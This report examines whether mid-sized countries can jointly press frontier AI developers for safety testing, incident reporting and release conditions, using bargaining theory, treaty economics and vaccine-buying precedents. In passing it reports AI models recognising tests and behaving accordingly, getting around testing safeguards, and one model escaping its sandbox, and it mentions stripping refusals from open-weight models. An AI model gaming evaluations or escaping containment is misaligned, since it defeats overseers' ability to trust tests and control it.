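# Can middle powers bargain collectively for safety commitments from frontier AI developers?

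## What middle powers want from frontier AI developers, and what they can withhold

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. They can write software, answer research questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A handful of companies build them, nearly all in the United States or China, and the best-known American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Most other countries buy these developers' products or download the models that some of them give away, and have little say in how developers test models or when they release them. Those decisions fall under the law of the developer's home state, which for most of these companies is the United States.

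During 2026, some governments outside the two leading countries began to ask whether they could get more by acting together. As in collective bargaining, countries that each make up a small part of a developer's business would agree on common terms, and the developer would have to meet them or lose all of that business at once. The terms concern safety: outside tests for dangerous abilities, prompt notice of serious accidents, and requirements that a developer must meet before selling or releasing a model.

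By the autumn, governments were making their requests publicly. In September, leaders and ministers from 20 countries, along with the president of the European Commission, called for mandatory testing before release (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In November, nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a longer text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). Neither document sets a penalty for refusing. Most of these governments are asking for cooperation from companies they do not govern, and what they could offer or withhold in return is still unsettled.

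### Who counts as a middle power

The current talk of middle-power coalitions goes back to a speech that Mark Carney, the prime minister of Canada, gave at the World Economic Forum on 20 January 2026. *Davos 2026* (Carney 2026) argued that mid-sized countries which deal individually with a great power end up competing "to be the most accommodating", and that they should combine instead. Most of the speech concerned trade, defence and Greenland. Only one sentence was about AI, and it described working with like-minded democracies so that Canada would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers" (giant cloud companies). Carney also said that Canada was forming buyers' clubs for minerals, anchored in the G7, to loosen the hold of a few suppliers. This approach could easily be extended to AI, though Carney did not propose doing so.

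Ten days after Carney's speech, a commentary in Internationale Politik, *The Carney Doctrine Needs a Dose of Realism* (2026), rated it the best account so far by a Western head of government of how middle powers could cope, but found it insufficiently realistic. In March, Canada and Norway agreed to reduce their dependence on foreign technology and to explore joint work on frontier models with safety built in from the start, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026).

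A workable definition of a middle power in AI is a country or bloc that has a sizeable market, industry or diplomatic weight but does not lead in frontier AI. Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the European Union fit almost any definition, but sources differ on which others to include. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for research proposals worth about $10 million, names five countries in Europe (France, Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland and the UK), five elsewhere (Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea) and blocs such as the EU, but says there is no fixed list. William Hague, a former British foreign secretary, includes many more countries. In *The Future of Multilateralism*, Hague (2026) looked to Western nations, Islamic countries and states from the rest of the world to keep international cooperation going. A memo from Uppsala University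 (2026) instead uses the term "AI bridge powers" for mid-sized economies that could pool computing power, energy, talent and data to build competitive models of their own.

Which countries count as middle powers is partly a matter of labelling, but the choice also determines what a coalition can offer or withhold. The Astralis list favours countries with a place in the chip supply chain, capital or technical staff. Kazakhstan, Kenya and Moldova signed the September call but are not on that list. They would bring users and add to the number of member states, which matters more at the United Nations than in a negotiation with OpenAI. France and Canada each have their own model developer (Mistral AI and Cohere), so they may hesitate to support a safety rule that would also bind that company.

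Not every middle power wants to bargain. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a research paper from Chatham House, sets out four strategies: specialising in one part of the supply chain, aligning with the US or China, sharing sovereignty with other countries, or hedging by using AI from several places. Only the third looks much like collective bargaining, and a country that has chosen to align with the US has a reason to stay out of it.

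### The three demands

A demand is of little use in a bargain unless both sides can tell afterwards whether the developer has met it. Most public demands in 2026 were worded too loosely for that.

Evaluation access means permission and technical means for outside experts to test a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour. It comes in levels:

- Ordinary use. The evaluators query the product that customers get, with its safeguards on. They learn whether the safeguards hold against the attacks they try. They learn much less about what the model could do if somebody got round them. Once a model is on sale, any government can have this level for the price of a subscription.
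- A version without safeguards. The developer supplies a model that does not refuse dangerous requests and switches off the filters around it, so that evaluators can measure directly whether it can, say, break into a computer network or help with a biological weapon. This matters because safeguards come off. The signatories in Paris referred to "abliteration", a way of stripping the refusals out of a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) anyone can download.
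- Internal documents and reasoning traces. The documents include the developer's own test results and its records of training. The traces are the working that a model writes out on the way to an answer, which can reveal that it has recognised a test and is behaving accordingly. The leaders who signed the September call noted that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards, and a good score from such a system is weak evidence unless someone can look behind it.

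Timing matters at all three levels. If evaluators get access before release, and have weeks rather than hours to test, the developer can change the product or stop its release in response to what they find. Access after release can still lead to repairs or a recall, unless the developer has published the weights, because it cannot retrieve copies that others have downloaded.

The September call rightly asks for testing before deployment, but it specifies the level of access only as "sufficient access to assess risks". In Paris the developers promised to support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company could plausibly claim to have kept that promise by giving a friendly consultancy two days with its public chatbot. A checkable clause would name the evaluator, the version of the model, the number of working days before release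 and what the evaluator may publish.

Incident reporting is a duty or promise to tell authorities about serious harm, loss of control or security breaches within a set time. Deaths and large financial damage are easy to include, and theft of a model's weights is a security breach even if no one has yet misused them. Near misses are harder to define. The signatories in Paris included "material precursor signals of serious harm", which could cover a great deal, or very little if each company judges what is material. Middle powers gain nothing if only the US government receives the reports, and the Paris text leaves open whether a developer tells its home state alone, the authorities in every country where it sells, or a shared office that passes reports on.

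Speed matters too, and the word "timely" in the Paris text sets no deadline. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, and 24 hours to alert an authority when lives are in imminent danger. A deadline also needs a defined starting point, because counting from when the company first learns of an incident is much stricter than counting from the end of its internal investigation.

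A safety condition is a requirement that a developer must meet before it may sell or release a model. The developer might have to pass a specified test, such as one showing that the model gives a novice no useful help in making a pathogen, protect the weights against theft to a stated standard, or have a working way to shut the model down. Much of what companies agreed to in 2026 does not make sales depend on compliance. In late September, for example, AI executives signed an accord to police themselves, which Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) described as "morally binding".

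Conditions also depend on the other two demands, because someone has to check that they are met. Hague argued that for technologies with military uses, agreements without inspection are worse than worthless, since honest states restrict themselves and the others do not. An evaluator who passes a model also has no simple way of knowing whether the company then sells that same model. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that proves cryptographically that an output came from a particular model without revealing its weights. Sacra's market-research profile *Anthropic* notes that the company has no plans to put it into use.

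### What a developer sells and what it does at home

All three demands can apply to products sold in a country or to a company's work in its own laboratories. Market access gives middle powers good leverage over the products but little over the laboratory work.

If Japan required an independent test of every model offered to Japanese customers, a developer that refused would lose the Japanese market. But a developer could legally keep selling last year's model in Japan while releasing its new one elsewhere and using a still stronger one internally. To influence what happens inside the company, Japan would have to make permission to sell a model depend on how the company trained it, what went wrong during development and how staff use it before release. Governments do this with other goods, for instance by allowing meat imports only from foreign slaughterhouses that have passed inspection.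 This works as long as the company wants to sell that model in that country, but it gives governments no leverage over a model the developer never sells.

This is a serious limit, because some worrying events happen before any sale. Hague's example, from April 2026, was Anthropic's warning that its model Mythos had broken out of its testing sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. A duty to report incidents involving products on the Japanese or Canadian market would not have covered that. Versions with restricted access cause a related problem. Sacra reports that Anthropic built Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on the same underlying model with different safeguards, and gave access to Mythos only through trusted programmes for cybersecurity and life-sciences work. A country that examined only the version on its market would be looking at the one with tighter safeguards. The limit may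 also become more serious. The Astralis Foundation expects AI that can automate AI research within a decade, perhaps much sooner, and at that point a developer's most consequential use of a model could be internal.

On paper, the Paris Declaration goes further than a market rule could. The developers committed to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". That promise covers activity inside the company, and a government outside the home state has few ways to find out whether the company has kept it.

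### What middle powers can withhold

The most obvious thing middle powers can withhold is permission to sell in their markets. The best figure for its value comes from Anthropic's IPO documents. About a third of the company's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to a Chinese-language news item on the documents, 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). Total revenue that year was $4.585 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*), so the foreign part was roughly $1.5 billion. It will be far larger now, since revenue for the third quarter of 2026 alone was $17 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

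User numbers give a rough minimum for how many people use OpenAI's and Google's products outside the United States. Sacra reports that in August 2026 ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users and Google's Gemini app had more than a billion monthly users. The United States has about 340 million people, so even if all of them used both products, each would have about 660 million users elsewhere. That number would be lower if people with more than one account were counted more than once.

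| Measure | Worldwide | Outside the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion | about $1.5 billion |
| Anthropic revenue, January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion | about $11 billion, if the share stayed at a third |
| ChatGPT weekly users, August 2026 | over 1 billion | at least about 660 million |
| Gemini app monthly users, August 2026 | over 1 billion | at least about 660 million |

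The right-hand column covers every foreign country, so any actual coalition would account for only part of it. User numbers are also a poor guide to revenue, since many users pay nothing. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses. According to Sacra, about 11,900 customers spending at least $100,000 a year brought in 74% of it over the twelve months to September. A government that closed its market would therefore mostly be taking a tool away from its own larger companies, which would probably object.

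Exclusion from foreign markets would probably cost Anthropic well below the third of its revenue that it earns there, at least while computing stays scarce. The loss could still be serious. Sacra reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Without a third of that quarter's revenue, the loss would have been about $6 billion, before any savings, and the company has $69.8 billion in commitments falling due within a year. No single customer accounts for as much as a tenth of its revenue, so a coalition representing most of its foreign revenue would outweigh any of them. But Anthropic blamed its weaker margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing, which suggests that it has more demand than capacity. If it lost customers abroad, it could drop its most expensive computing or serve other customers.

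A sales ban would also have to cover resellers. About 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through distribution partners such as Amazon and Google, so a government that banned Claude, Anthropic's model, would also interfere with those American companies' cloud businesses, giving the US government more reason to oppose the ban.

Public contracts provide less leverage but are easier to use. Ministries, hospitals and armed forces can decline to buy from a developer that refuses testing, without stopping anyone else from using its products. A contract can also specify details that declarations leave out, such as the evaluator's name and the reporting deadline.

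Data centres need land and electricity. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases come to about $895 billion, and Canada, which Prime Minister Carney called an energy superpower, could house some of the capacity they cover. A government can refuse a site or a grid connection, though the developer can often build elsewhere. Chip-making equipment is harder to replace because the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But ASML sells to chip manufacturers, so withholding its machines would hurt buyers of computing everywhere, including middle powers.

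A government that withholds expertise also loses something itself. The UK set up the first AI safety institute, and developers benefit when skilled outsiders find faults in their models, but an institute that stopped testing in protest would give up the access its government wanted. Withholding capital has a similar drawback. GIC, one of Singapore's state investors, co-led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026, and MGX of Abu Dhabi was another lead investor. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates both signed the September call. Anthropic may listen to their funds where it would not listen to a foreign regulator, but the funds also gain when Anthropic sells more.

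Refusing to buy frontier AI also carries risks for middle powers. According to the Uppsala memo, countries that limit their use of foreign AI to avoid dependence risk falling irreversibly behind, economically and militarily. Those that adopt it freely are exposed to "the selective withholding of frontier capabilities" by the states that control it. A middle power that threatens to stop buying therefore has to consider that the supplier, or the supplier's government, can cut off its access.

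## When joining forces strengthens buyers, and when a coalition breaks

How far a threat to stop buying will move a seller depends on what each side would have left if the talks failed. Economists call this a party's outside option. The usual rule for predicting where a negotiation ends, which the mathematician John Nash put forward in 1950, gives each side its outside option plus a share of whatever the agreement adds:

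payoff = own outside option + share × (total value of the deal − both outside options)

In the simplest version, each side's share is one half. Peters (2014), in *Bargaining Power and the Effects of Joint Negotiation*, lets the share vary between 0 and 1 to account for negotiating skill and anything else the rule does not explain.

The rule favours the side that would lose less without a deal. Suppose a developer earns 20 from selling in a country, and the country would lose 50 without the product. The sale is worth 70 to them together, so an even split would give each 35, but the developer currently gets only 20. A government that reopened the terms with only a sales ban to fall back on could therefore expect to pay more, and would have no leverage to ask for a safety test as well.

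To get better terms, a government has to improve its outside option or worsen the developer's. Joining with other buyers can do either, but only under certain conditions.

### Four states and one developer

Suppose four equal states want a developer to let outside experts test each new model before release. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking by size matters.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
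| Developer's profit from each state | 20 |
| Developer's cost of meeting the demand, paid once however many states ask | 30 |
| Value of the result to each state, whether or not it joined in the demand | 10 |
| Cost to a state of banning the product | 50 |
| Cost to each coalition member if the home state retaliates | 15 |

A single state that threatens to shut the developer out fails, because the developer would rather lose 20 than spend 30. Two states that make the demand together succeed, because the developer would lose 40 by refusing. The demand is also reasonable, because the four states together value the test at 40, more than the 30 it costs. So far, though, this assumes that the developer believes the threat.

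### Why size helps some buyers and not others

The economist J. K. Galbraith gave the idea of organised buyers its best-known name, "countervailing power", in a 1952 book. He argued, in a chapter reprinted in *The Essential Galbraith* (2001), that power on one side of a market leads to power on the other. American steelworkers formed a strong union because the steel companies were strong, and grocery chains grew large enough to force down manufacturers' prices. A big retailer could make the goods itself or buy them all from one supplier, but more often it only had to keep suppliers unsure of its next order.

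Galbraith thought this would usually happen on its own, but he admitted some limits, two of which matter here. First, buyers need some capacity to organise, which sovereign states have only in part. Second, the method fails when demand exceeds supply, because a seller with a queue of customers has no reason to give in to any one of them. Anthropic seems to have been in roughly that position in 2026, when it was short of computing capacity.

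Later economists tried to work out when a larger buyer gets better terms. *Countervailing Power* (Snyder 2008) surveys their answers. Some are simple, such as that delivering to one warehouse may cost less per unit than delivering to fifty shops. For bargaining, the main condition is that losing all the partners at once must hurt the other side more than the sum of losing each alone. Peters illustrates this with two similar hospitals that negotiate with a health insurer. The insurer loses little by dropping either hospital, since patients will accept the other one. If it drops both, many patients will have to use a hospital they like less or change insurer, so the hospitals gain by negotiating together. If no patient saw the two hospitals as substitutes, the insurer's loss from dropping both would equal the sum of the two separate losses, and negotiating together would not increase it.

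The hospitals are sellers, but the same reasoning applies to buyers, where whether a large buyer pays less per unit depends on the seller's costs. *Do buyer-size discounts depend on the curvature of the surplus function?* (Normann, Ruffle and Snyder, 2007) tested this with 72 participants in a London laboratory. Each market had one seller, two small buyers who wanted one unit each, and a large buyer who wanted two. In one version, the four units cost the seller 0, 5, 15 and 60. In theory, a small buyer then has to cover the cost of the last unit, 60, while the large buyer has to cover the last two, which cost 75 together, or 37.5 each. Large buyers bid only 12% less per unit on average. When every unit cost 20, or when each unit cost less than the one before, large and small buyers bid almost the same per unit.

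Size can even weaken a buyer's bargaining position. Chipty and Snyder (1999), in *The Role of Firm Size in Bilateral Bargaining*, studied cable television operators, which buy programming from outside suppliers. They estimated from advertising revenue that a supplier's gains grew faster than its sales. A supplier would therefore lose less if two operators left together than the sum of what it would lose if each left alone, so merging weakens the operators' position. Chipty and Snyder concluded that operators merged for efficiency rather than bargaining strength.

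Which case fits an AI developer depends largely on how scarce computing capacity is. If it is scarce, a developer that lost one state could sell that state's share to waiting customers, but would struggle to resell the shares of four states at once, so pooling helps the states. If capacity is plentiful, the profits from each state roughly add up.

The example assumes that the losses add up, so losing two states costs the developer 40, twice the cost of losing one. Pooling helps in the example for a different reason. A seller gives up revenue from every buyer who gets a price cut, but the developer pays for the safety test only once, and losing two states' business would cost it more than the test. Two states that made the same threat on the same day without consulting each other would do just as well, but a coalition gives each of them some assurance that it will not be alone. If the developer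 had a waiting list that could fill the capacity freed by one state but no more, losing two states would cost it only 20, and it would take three to make it comply.

A coalition can also weaken its position by growing too large. In a model, Raskovich (2000), in *Pivotal Buyers and Bargaining Power*, found that firms bargain from a worse position after merging into a buyer so important that the supplier would not produce without it, because they can no longer rely on other buyers to cover the supplier's costs. A coalition might face this problem if a developer could not afford to train its next model without the members' money. Adilov and Alexander (2002), in *Asymmetric Bargaining Power and Pivotal Buyers*, replied that the result depends on every buyer getting the same share of the gains. If larger buyers are also more patient or better informed, they can still benefit from merging.

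### Threats that a government would carry out

The two states in the example threatened to ban the product. Each would lose 50 from a ban, and the most they could gain is a test worth 10. The developer can work this out, so it refuses, expecting that neither government will carry out the threat. Adding members does not help, because each new member would also lose 50.

Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, describes the same difficulty in environmental treaties. A treaty can threaten severe punishment, but punishing usually hurts the countries that do it, and more severe punishments hurt them more. A threat is credible if its maker could bear to carry it out or if it takes effect automatically.

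A fine meets that standard better than a ban. Suppose each of the two states fines the developer 16 if it refuses to run the test. People and companies keep the product, and each state collects money and pays only to run the scheme. Refusing would cost the developer 32 in total fines, more than the 30 it would spend on the test, so it runs the test.

With two states, any fine above 15 and below 20 works. If each state set a fine of 14, the developer would pay 28 and skip the test. If a state set its fine above 20, the developer would do better to leave, and the fine would cause the loss of 50 that the government was trying to avoid. A single state therefore cannot succeed by setting a fine of 31. EU law already provides for fines on AI developers, but it sets them as a share of worldwide turnover, so a fine can exceed what a company earns in Europe.

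Each government may be willing to settle for payment, since it would rather have 16 in cash than a test worth 10 to it. A law that fixes the amount in advance and gives ministers little power to waive it or negotiate it down protects the demand for the test as well as the threat.

### Free riding

Once two states have won the test, the other two benefit as well. Each gains 10 without passing a law, hiring an inspector or annoying Washington. This free riding does little harm as long as membership is almost no burden. When the burden is significant, every state would prefer that others bear it.

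The standard model of this problem comes from *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994). No court can force a sovereign state to join a treaty or stay in one, so Barrett asked which treaties would hold together without force. A treaty is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Members have some reason to stay, because the others do more when a country joins and less when one leaves. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* points out that doing less punishes the remaining members as well as the country that left.

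In a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, Barrett (1995), in *The economics of international agreements for the protection of environmental and agricultural resources*, worked through a case with ten identical countries. Every country benefits from all the pollution that any of them prevents, and each pays for its own share of the work, at a cost that rises steeply with effort. Members choose what is best for the members as a group, and outsiders each choose what is best for themselves. The FAO report gives these payoffs:

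| Countries in the treaty | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

A country gets 4,600 whether it stays outside a treaty of two or joins as the third member, and Barrett assumes that it joins. A country outside a treaty of three gets 6,200 but would get only 5,600 as the fourth member, so it stays out. The treaty therefore stops at three members and secures only about 12% of the possible gain, although all ten countries would do far better if everyone joined.

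The figure of three depends on assumptions about costs and benefits, and under other assumptions Barrett's stable coalitions range from no countries to all of them. The more durable finding, from Barrett (1997), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, is that nearly 200 countries can sustain full cooperation only when the total gains from it are small. Large gains usually require large contributions, which give members a strong incentive to leave. The remaining members could deter departures only by threatening punishments they would not want to carry out. A working paper, *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade*, adds world markets in goods and fuel to the basic model and finds stable coalitions that may be significantly larger. According to the paper, this is good news only if the larger coalitions also cut emissions more.

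This suggests some caution about long lists of signatories, such as the 20 countries that signed the September call. If many states can sign a text without giving anything up, they may be asking for little more than developers would have done anyway.

### Retaliation and side deals

In the example, if the developer's home state retaliates, each member loses 15 through tariffs or lost access, which is more than the 10 the test is worth to it. No state will now join, even one whose membership would be decisive. This is a bad result for the four states as a group, because a coalition of two would still bring them a total benefit of 40 against losses of 30. However, the two members would bear all the losses and receive only half the benefit.

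Suppose the coalition also offers a benefit that only members get, worth 8 to each, such as a shared team of evaluators or detailed test results that outsiders see only in summary. Whether a state joins now depends on whether the demand would fail without that state.

| State's decision | What it gains | What it gives up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Become the second member, no members-only benefit | 10 | 15 | stays out |
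| Become the second member, with the benefit | 10 + 8 = 18 | 15 | joins |
| Become the third member, with the benefit | 8 | 15 | stays out |
| Leave a coalition of two for a side deal worth 5 | 5 + 15 = 20 | 18 | leaves |

The third state will get the test whether or not it joins, so only the 8 affects its decision. The coalition therefore settles at two members and needs both.

The coalition is easy to break because each member is only 3 better off than it would be with no coalition at all. If the developer or its home state offers one member a side deal worth 5, such as a data centre or a tariff exemption, that state also avoids 15 in retaliation by leaving, so it comes out ahead. The demand then fails, because one state alone is not enough to win it. The developer has avoided a cost of 30 by paying 5, and any payment over 3 would have been enough.

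### What the remedies can do

Treaty drafters' standard answer to the fear of being left alone is a minimum-participation clause, under which an agreement takes effect only when a set number of states have joined. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) reports that almost all environmental treaties have one, and that the clause was highly effective at getting players to cooperate in an experiment. In *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009) explain that countries that would like to free ride still accept this constraint because it can hold together a coalition of some, if not all, countries.

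In the example, the first state to join would suffer retaliation of 15 without securing a test, so no state wants to go first. The table above doesn't show this problem, but the clause solves it. If the agreement takes effect only when two states have signed, the first can sign without incurring that loss. But without the members-only benefit, each member still loses 5 on balance, whether the threshold is two or four.

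The coalition also cannot easily use the clause to recruit a member it does not need. Suppose two states announce that they will act only if a third joins. If the third refuses, the two still gain 3 each by acting without it, so it can safely wait for them to drop the condition. In Barrett's 1997 paper, a threat is credible only if the countries that made it would not be better off, as a group, renegotiating it when the time comes.

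Larger members-only benefits would bring in more states. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer used such a benefit by threatening to restrict trade with countries that stayed out. *Earth stewardship* recounts that the economist William Nordhaus proposed a similar club for climate, whose members give each other trade benefits that outsiders do not get. In the example, the benefit would have to exceed 15 before a third state joined. At 16, all four would join, and each would be ahead by 11. A developer could still break up the coalition one state at a time. The first two to leave would each want a little over 1, because the test would go ahead without them, and the third would want a little over 11. The total is about 13, more than the 3 it took before but still much less than 30.

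A compensation fund addresses retaliation by sharing its cost. If only the two members share it, each still pays 15, so the states that benefit without being punished have to contribute too. If all four split the bill of 30, each pays 7.5 for a test worth 10 and gains 2.5, even without a members-only benefit. If one refuses, the other three would each pay 10 and gain nothing. They would then have no reason to continue, so the refuser cannot count on benefiting without paying. A fund combined with a threshold of four therefore works in theory.

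The arrangement works only if the home state punishes the two states that make the demand and leaves the contributors alone. If it retaliates against all four, their combined losses rise to 60, more than the test is worth to all of them together. The contributors may also fail to pay when the time comes. In Barrett's account of the Montreal Protocol, compensation helped bring in poorer countries, but the difficulty then became getting the rich ones to pay.

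An equal-treatment clause would discourage side deals by requiring the developer to give the states that stay whatever it offers to one that leaves. In a coalition of two, a side deal worth 5 would then cost the developer 10, which is still much less than 30. At 5 per member, the clause would start to protect a coalition only if it had more than six members. It also would not cover offers from the home state, which never agreed to the clause and can offer defence cooperation or tariff relief.

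A deposit would do more to hold the coalition together. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* notes that states need a reason to remain in a treaty as well as reasons to join and comply. If each of the two members had placed 3 in a fund and would forfeit it by leaving, the side deal of 5 would fail, because leaving would bring in 17 and cost 18. For breaking the coalition to cost the developer more than the test itself, each deposit would have to be 27, which few finance ministries would put up to protect a gain of 3.

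### What the example leaves out

Governments and developers deal with each other repeatedly, which in principle helps a coalition hold together. If states care enough about the future, they can deter betrayal by threatening to stop cooperating for good. In the ten-country case, the FAO report finds that this threat could sustain full cooperation among any number of countries, provided each gives next year's payoff at least half the weight of this year's. But the threat is less credible because the countries know beforehand that they would all gain by forgiving a betrayal and starting again. Repetition therefore helps but does not remove the limits on coalition size.

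States are also unequal. A state worth 35 to the developer could get the test on its own by setting a fine of 31, leaving the others to decide only whether to help. Differences also make it easier to predict who will join, since some countries gain more than others, though Barrett notes that more than one stable coalition may then be possible.

Uncertainty can help the coalition, because the developer cannot be sure that a government would lose 50 from a ban, or that an angry parliament would take that loss into account. Facing two states, the developer would comply if it thought a joint ban was more than 75% likely. But it may guess wrong, and the governments must then either accept the loss or back down in public.

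Competition between developers probably matters most. If users can switch to a similar model, a state loses much less than 50 by banning one product, and a coalition can offer its whole market to the first company that accepts the test. Snyder reports that studies of drugs and hospital services found discounts for large buyers only where suppliers competed. But a company that accepts the test alone may lose customers to rivals that release sooner, which would raise its loss above 30. A rule that covers every developer avoids this, but then the coalition has no untested rival to turn to.

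The example also assumes that retaliation is certain. Tariffs raise prices for the home state's own buyers, and cutting off foreign customers reduces its own companies' revenue. A coalition can therefore question whether the home state would accept this harm to carry out its threats, just as the developer questioned whether a government would accept the harm from a ban.

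## Medicines: joint price negotiations with drug companies

Drug companies and frontier AI developers have similar cost structures. A new medicine takes years and a lot of money to develop, but each additional dose is usually cheap to make. The medicine may have only one seller at first. A health minister can hardly refuse a treatment for dying children, just as a government would struggle to take away an AI tool that its hospitals and businesses rely on.

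Low production costs let a company sell the same medicine at very different prices. Moon, Jambert and colleagues (2011), in *A win-win solution*, call this tiered pricing, in which rich countries pay more than poor ones and the seller decides which countries pay which price. *Procurement of Category 2 Vaccines in China* reports that in 2015 a dose of pneumococcal vaccine, which protects children against pneumonia, cost an average of $4.18 in poor countries supported by Gavi, the international vaccine fund. Other middle-income countries paid $20.51 and high-income countries $51.60. Middle-income countries have the most to gain from buying together, and some have done so for more than 40 years.

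### The vaccine fund of the Americas

The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), which is also the World Health Organization's office for the Americas, opened its Revolving Fund for vaccines in 1979. Health ministries forecast their needs, and PAHO adds up the orders, runs an international tender and charges every member the same price. Between 1979 and 2008 the fund grew from eight buyers to 41, and its annual purchases rose from $2.3 million to $271.7 million, according to PAHO's *The Pan American Health Organization Revolving Fund for Vaccine Procurement* (2009). In 2025 the vaccine fund and a sister fund for medicines together served 42 countries and territories, and PAHO (2026) puts their purchases at $910 million, including 234 million doses of vaccine.

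The fund also demanded the lowest price in the world. Its contracts capped the price at the agreed level for one year, and a supplier that later offered the vaccine to anyone for less had to give the fund the same price. The fund's threat was to give the region's order to a competitor, which works only if another company sells the vaccine.

Countries that bought older vaccines through PAHO's fund usually paid less. PAHO estimates that its members would have paid at least 75% more for the 13 most-used routine vaccines without the fund, though PAHO manages the fund itself. For the newer 13-strain pneumococcal vaccine, PAHO reported in a presentation that its price had fallen by more than 30% since 2018, and that similar countries in other regions paid two or three times as much.

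Members also get credit. PAHO pays the supplier, and the member's ministry has 60 days to repay it. This credit covered about $700 million of orders in 2024 and 2025, roughly 40% of the total, according to PAHO's *Report on the Charge Assessed on the Procurement of Public Health Supplies* (2026). A country that left would lose the credit. Members pay a 4.25% charge on their purchases, and most of that charge goes into the capital behind the loans. Some members are slow to repay, and in March 2026 they owed $14.3 million on invoices more than 540 days old.

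Members do not have to buy everything through the fund. *Seasonal Influenza Vaccination Programs in the Americas* reports that 32 of the 41 countries and territories with flu vaccination programmes get their vaccine through the fund. Argentina, Brazil and Mexico are among those that make their own or buy directly. The fund has kept operating without their flu orders, but they are some of the largest buyers in the region.

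The lowest-price clause caused the most serious dispute, and organisations that buy for the poor opposed it. Suppose a company sells the fund 10 million doses at $20 each and could sell another 10 million to poorer countries at $4. The second sale would bring in $40 million, but the clause would then force the company to cut the fund's price to $4 as well, which would cost it $160 million. The company would therefore rather not make the second sale.

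This became a practical problem in 2008, when the fund agreed a price of $26.35 a dose with the only maker of an earlier pneumococcal vaccine. (Moon and colleagues give $21.75 for 2008–2009.) Guyana, Honduras and Nicaragua qualified for Gavi's support and asked it for enough money to pay that price. Gavi's board refused and reaffirmed its commitment to tiered pricing. Its executive committee then accepted in principle the manufacturer's offer of 3.1 million free doses for Rwanda and Gambia, but none for the Americas. The World Bank also objected to the clause, because the bank was preparing a scheme to supply poor countries with a newer version for no more than $3.50 a dose.

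The poorest members now had a reason to leave. At a meeting in June 2009, some participants worried that these countries would buy more cheaply elsewhere and weaken the fund. PAHO records that the members stayed, and that Nicaragua's vice-minister of health spoke in the fund's defence, although her country was among those that had by then waited more than a year for vaccine.

The clause held up less well than the membership. *Principles of the Pan American Health Organization Revolving Fund for Vaccine Procurement* (PAHO, 2013) acknowledged that PAHO staff had granted exceptions under pressure from industry and international funders. *The Right Shot*, a report from Médecins Sans Frontières, describes companies also avoiding the clause by selling Gavi a different presentation of a vaccine, such as another size of vial, so that the lower price did not count. In October 2013 the member states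 told PAHO's director to run the fund "without exception" and to review the concessions. PAHO's current operating manual for health ministries (2025) does not mention the clause, so it is unclear how many suppliers still accept it.

A developer that had promised to let a coalition of governments test "the model" could get around that promise by selling a slightly different version under another name, as vaccine makers did with their vials.

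### Beneluxa and the drugs for rare diseases

The Beneluxa Initiative began in 2015, when Belgium and the Netherlands started working together on expensive new drugs. Luxembourg joined that September and Austria in June 2016, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *Emerging Collaboration in EU Drug Pricing and Reimbursement*, and Ireland followed in 2018. Members assess a drug together and may then negotiate together, but each government decides whether its health system will pay. Unlike PAHO's fund, the initiative does not buy anything.

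Their first attempt, over the price of Vertex's drug Orkambi, failed. Orkambi treats a form of cystic fibrosis that affected about 750 people in the Netherlands. On 23 May 2017 the Dutch and Belgian governments ended their joint talks because they could not agree on an acceptable price, and the Beneluxa Initiative's *Press releases* record that the Netherlands would therefore not cover the drug. The Dutch government had carried out its threat, leaving its own patients without coverage. Vertex did not give way, perhaps because it was also in dispute with England's health service, a much larger customer that would have wanted the same discount. In October 2017 the Netherlands reached its own confidential agreement with Vertex.

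The first success came in July 2018 with Spinraza, Biogen's drug for spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that destroys muscle. The list price was €83,000 an injection, according to Delano's *What the Beneluxa group is bargaining for*. At that price, the six injections in a patient's first year would have cost €498,000, and the three in each later year €249,000. Biogen accepted a lower price, but nobody disclosed it. Only Belgium and the Netherlands took part, and PMLive reports that even these two got different terms.

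In 2021 Belgium, Ireland and the Netherlands reached a joint agreement with Novartis on Zolgensma, a gene therapy for the same disease priced at about €2 million for a single infusion (Adams, 2022). The price talks began in July of that year, after a joint assessment of the drug (Government of Ireland, *Minister for Health announces HSE approval to reimburse Zolgensma*). The three countries later agreed terms for Libmeldy, a gene therapy for another rare childhood disease (NCPE, *Beneluxa Initiative*).

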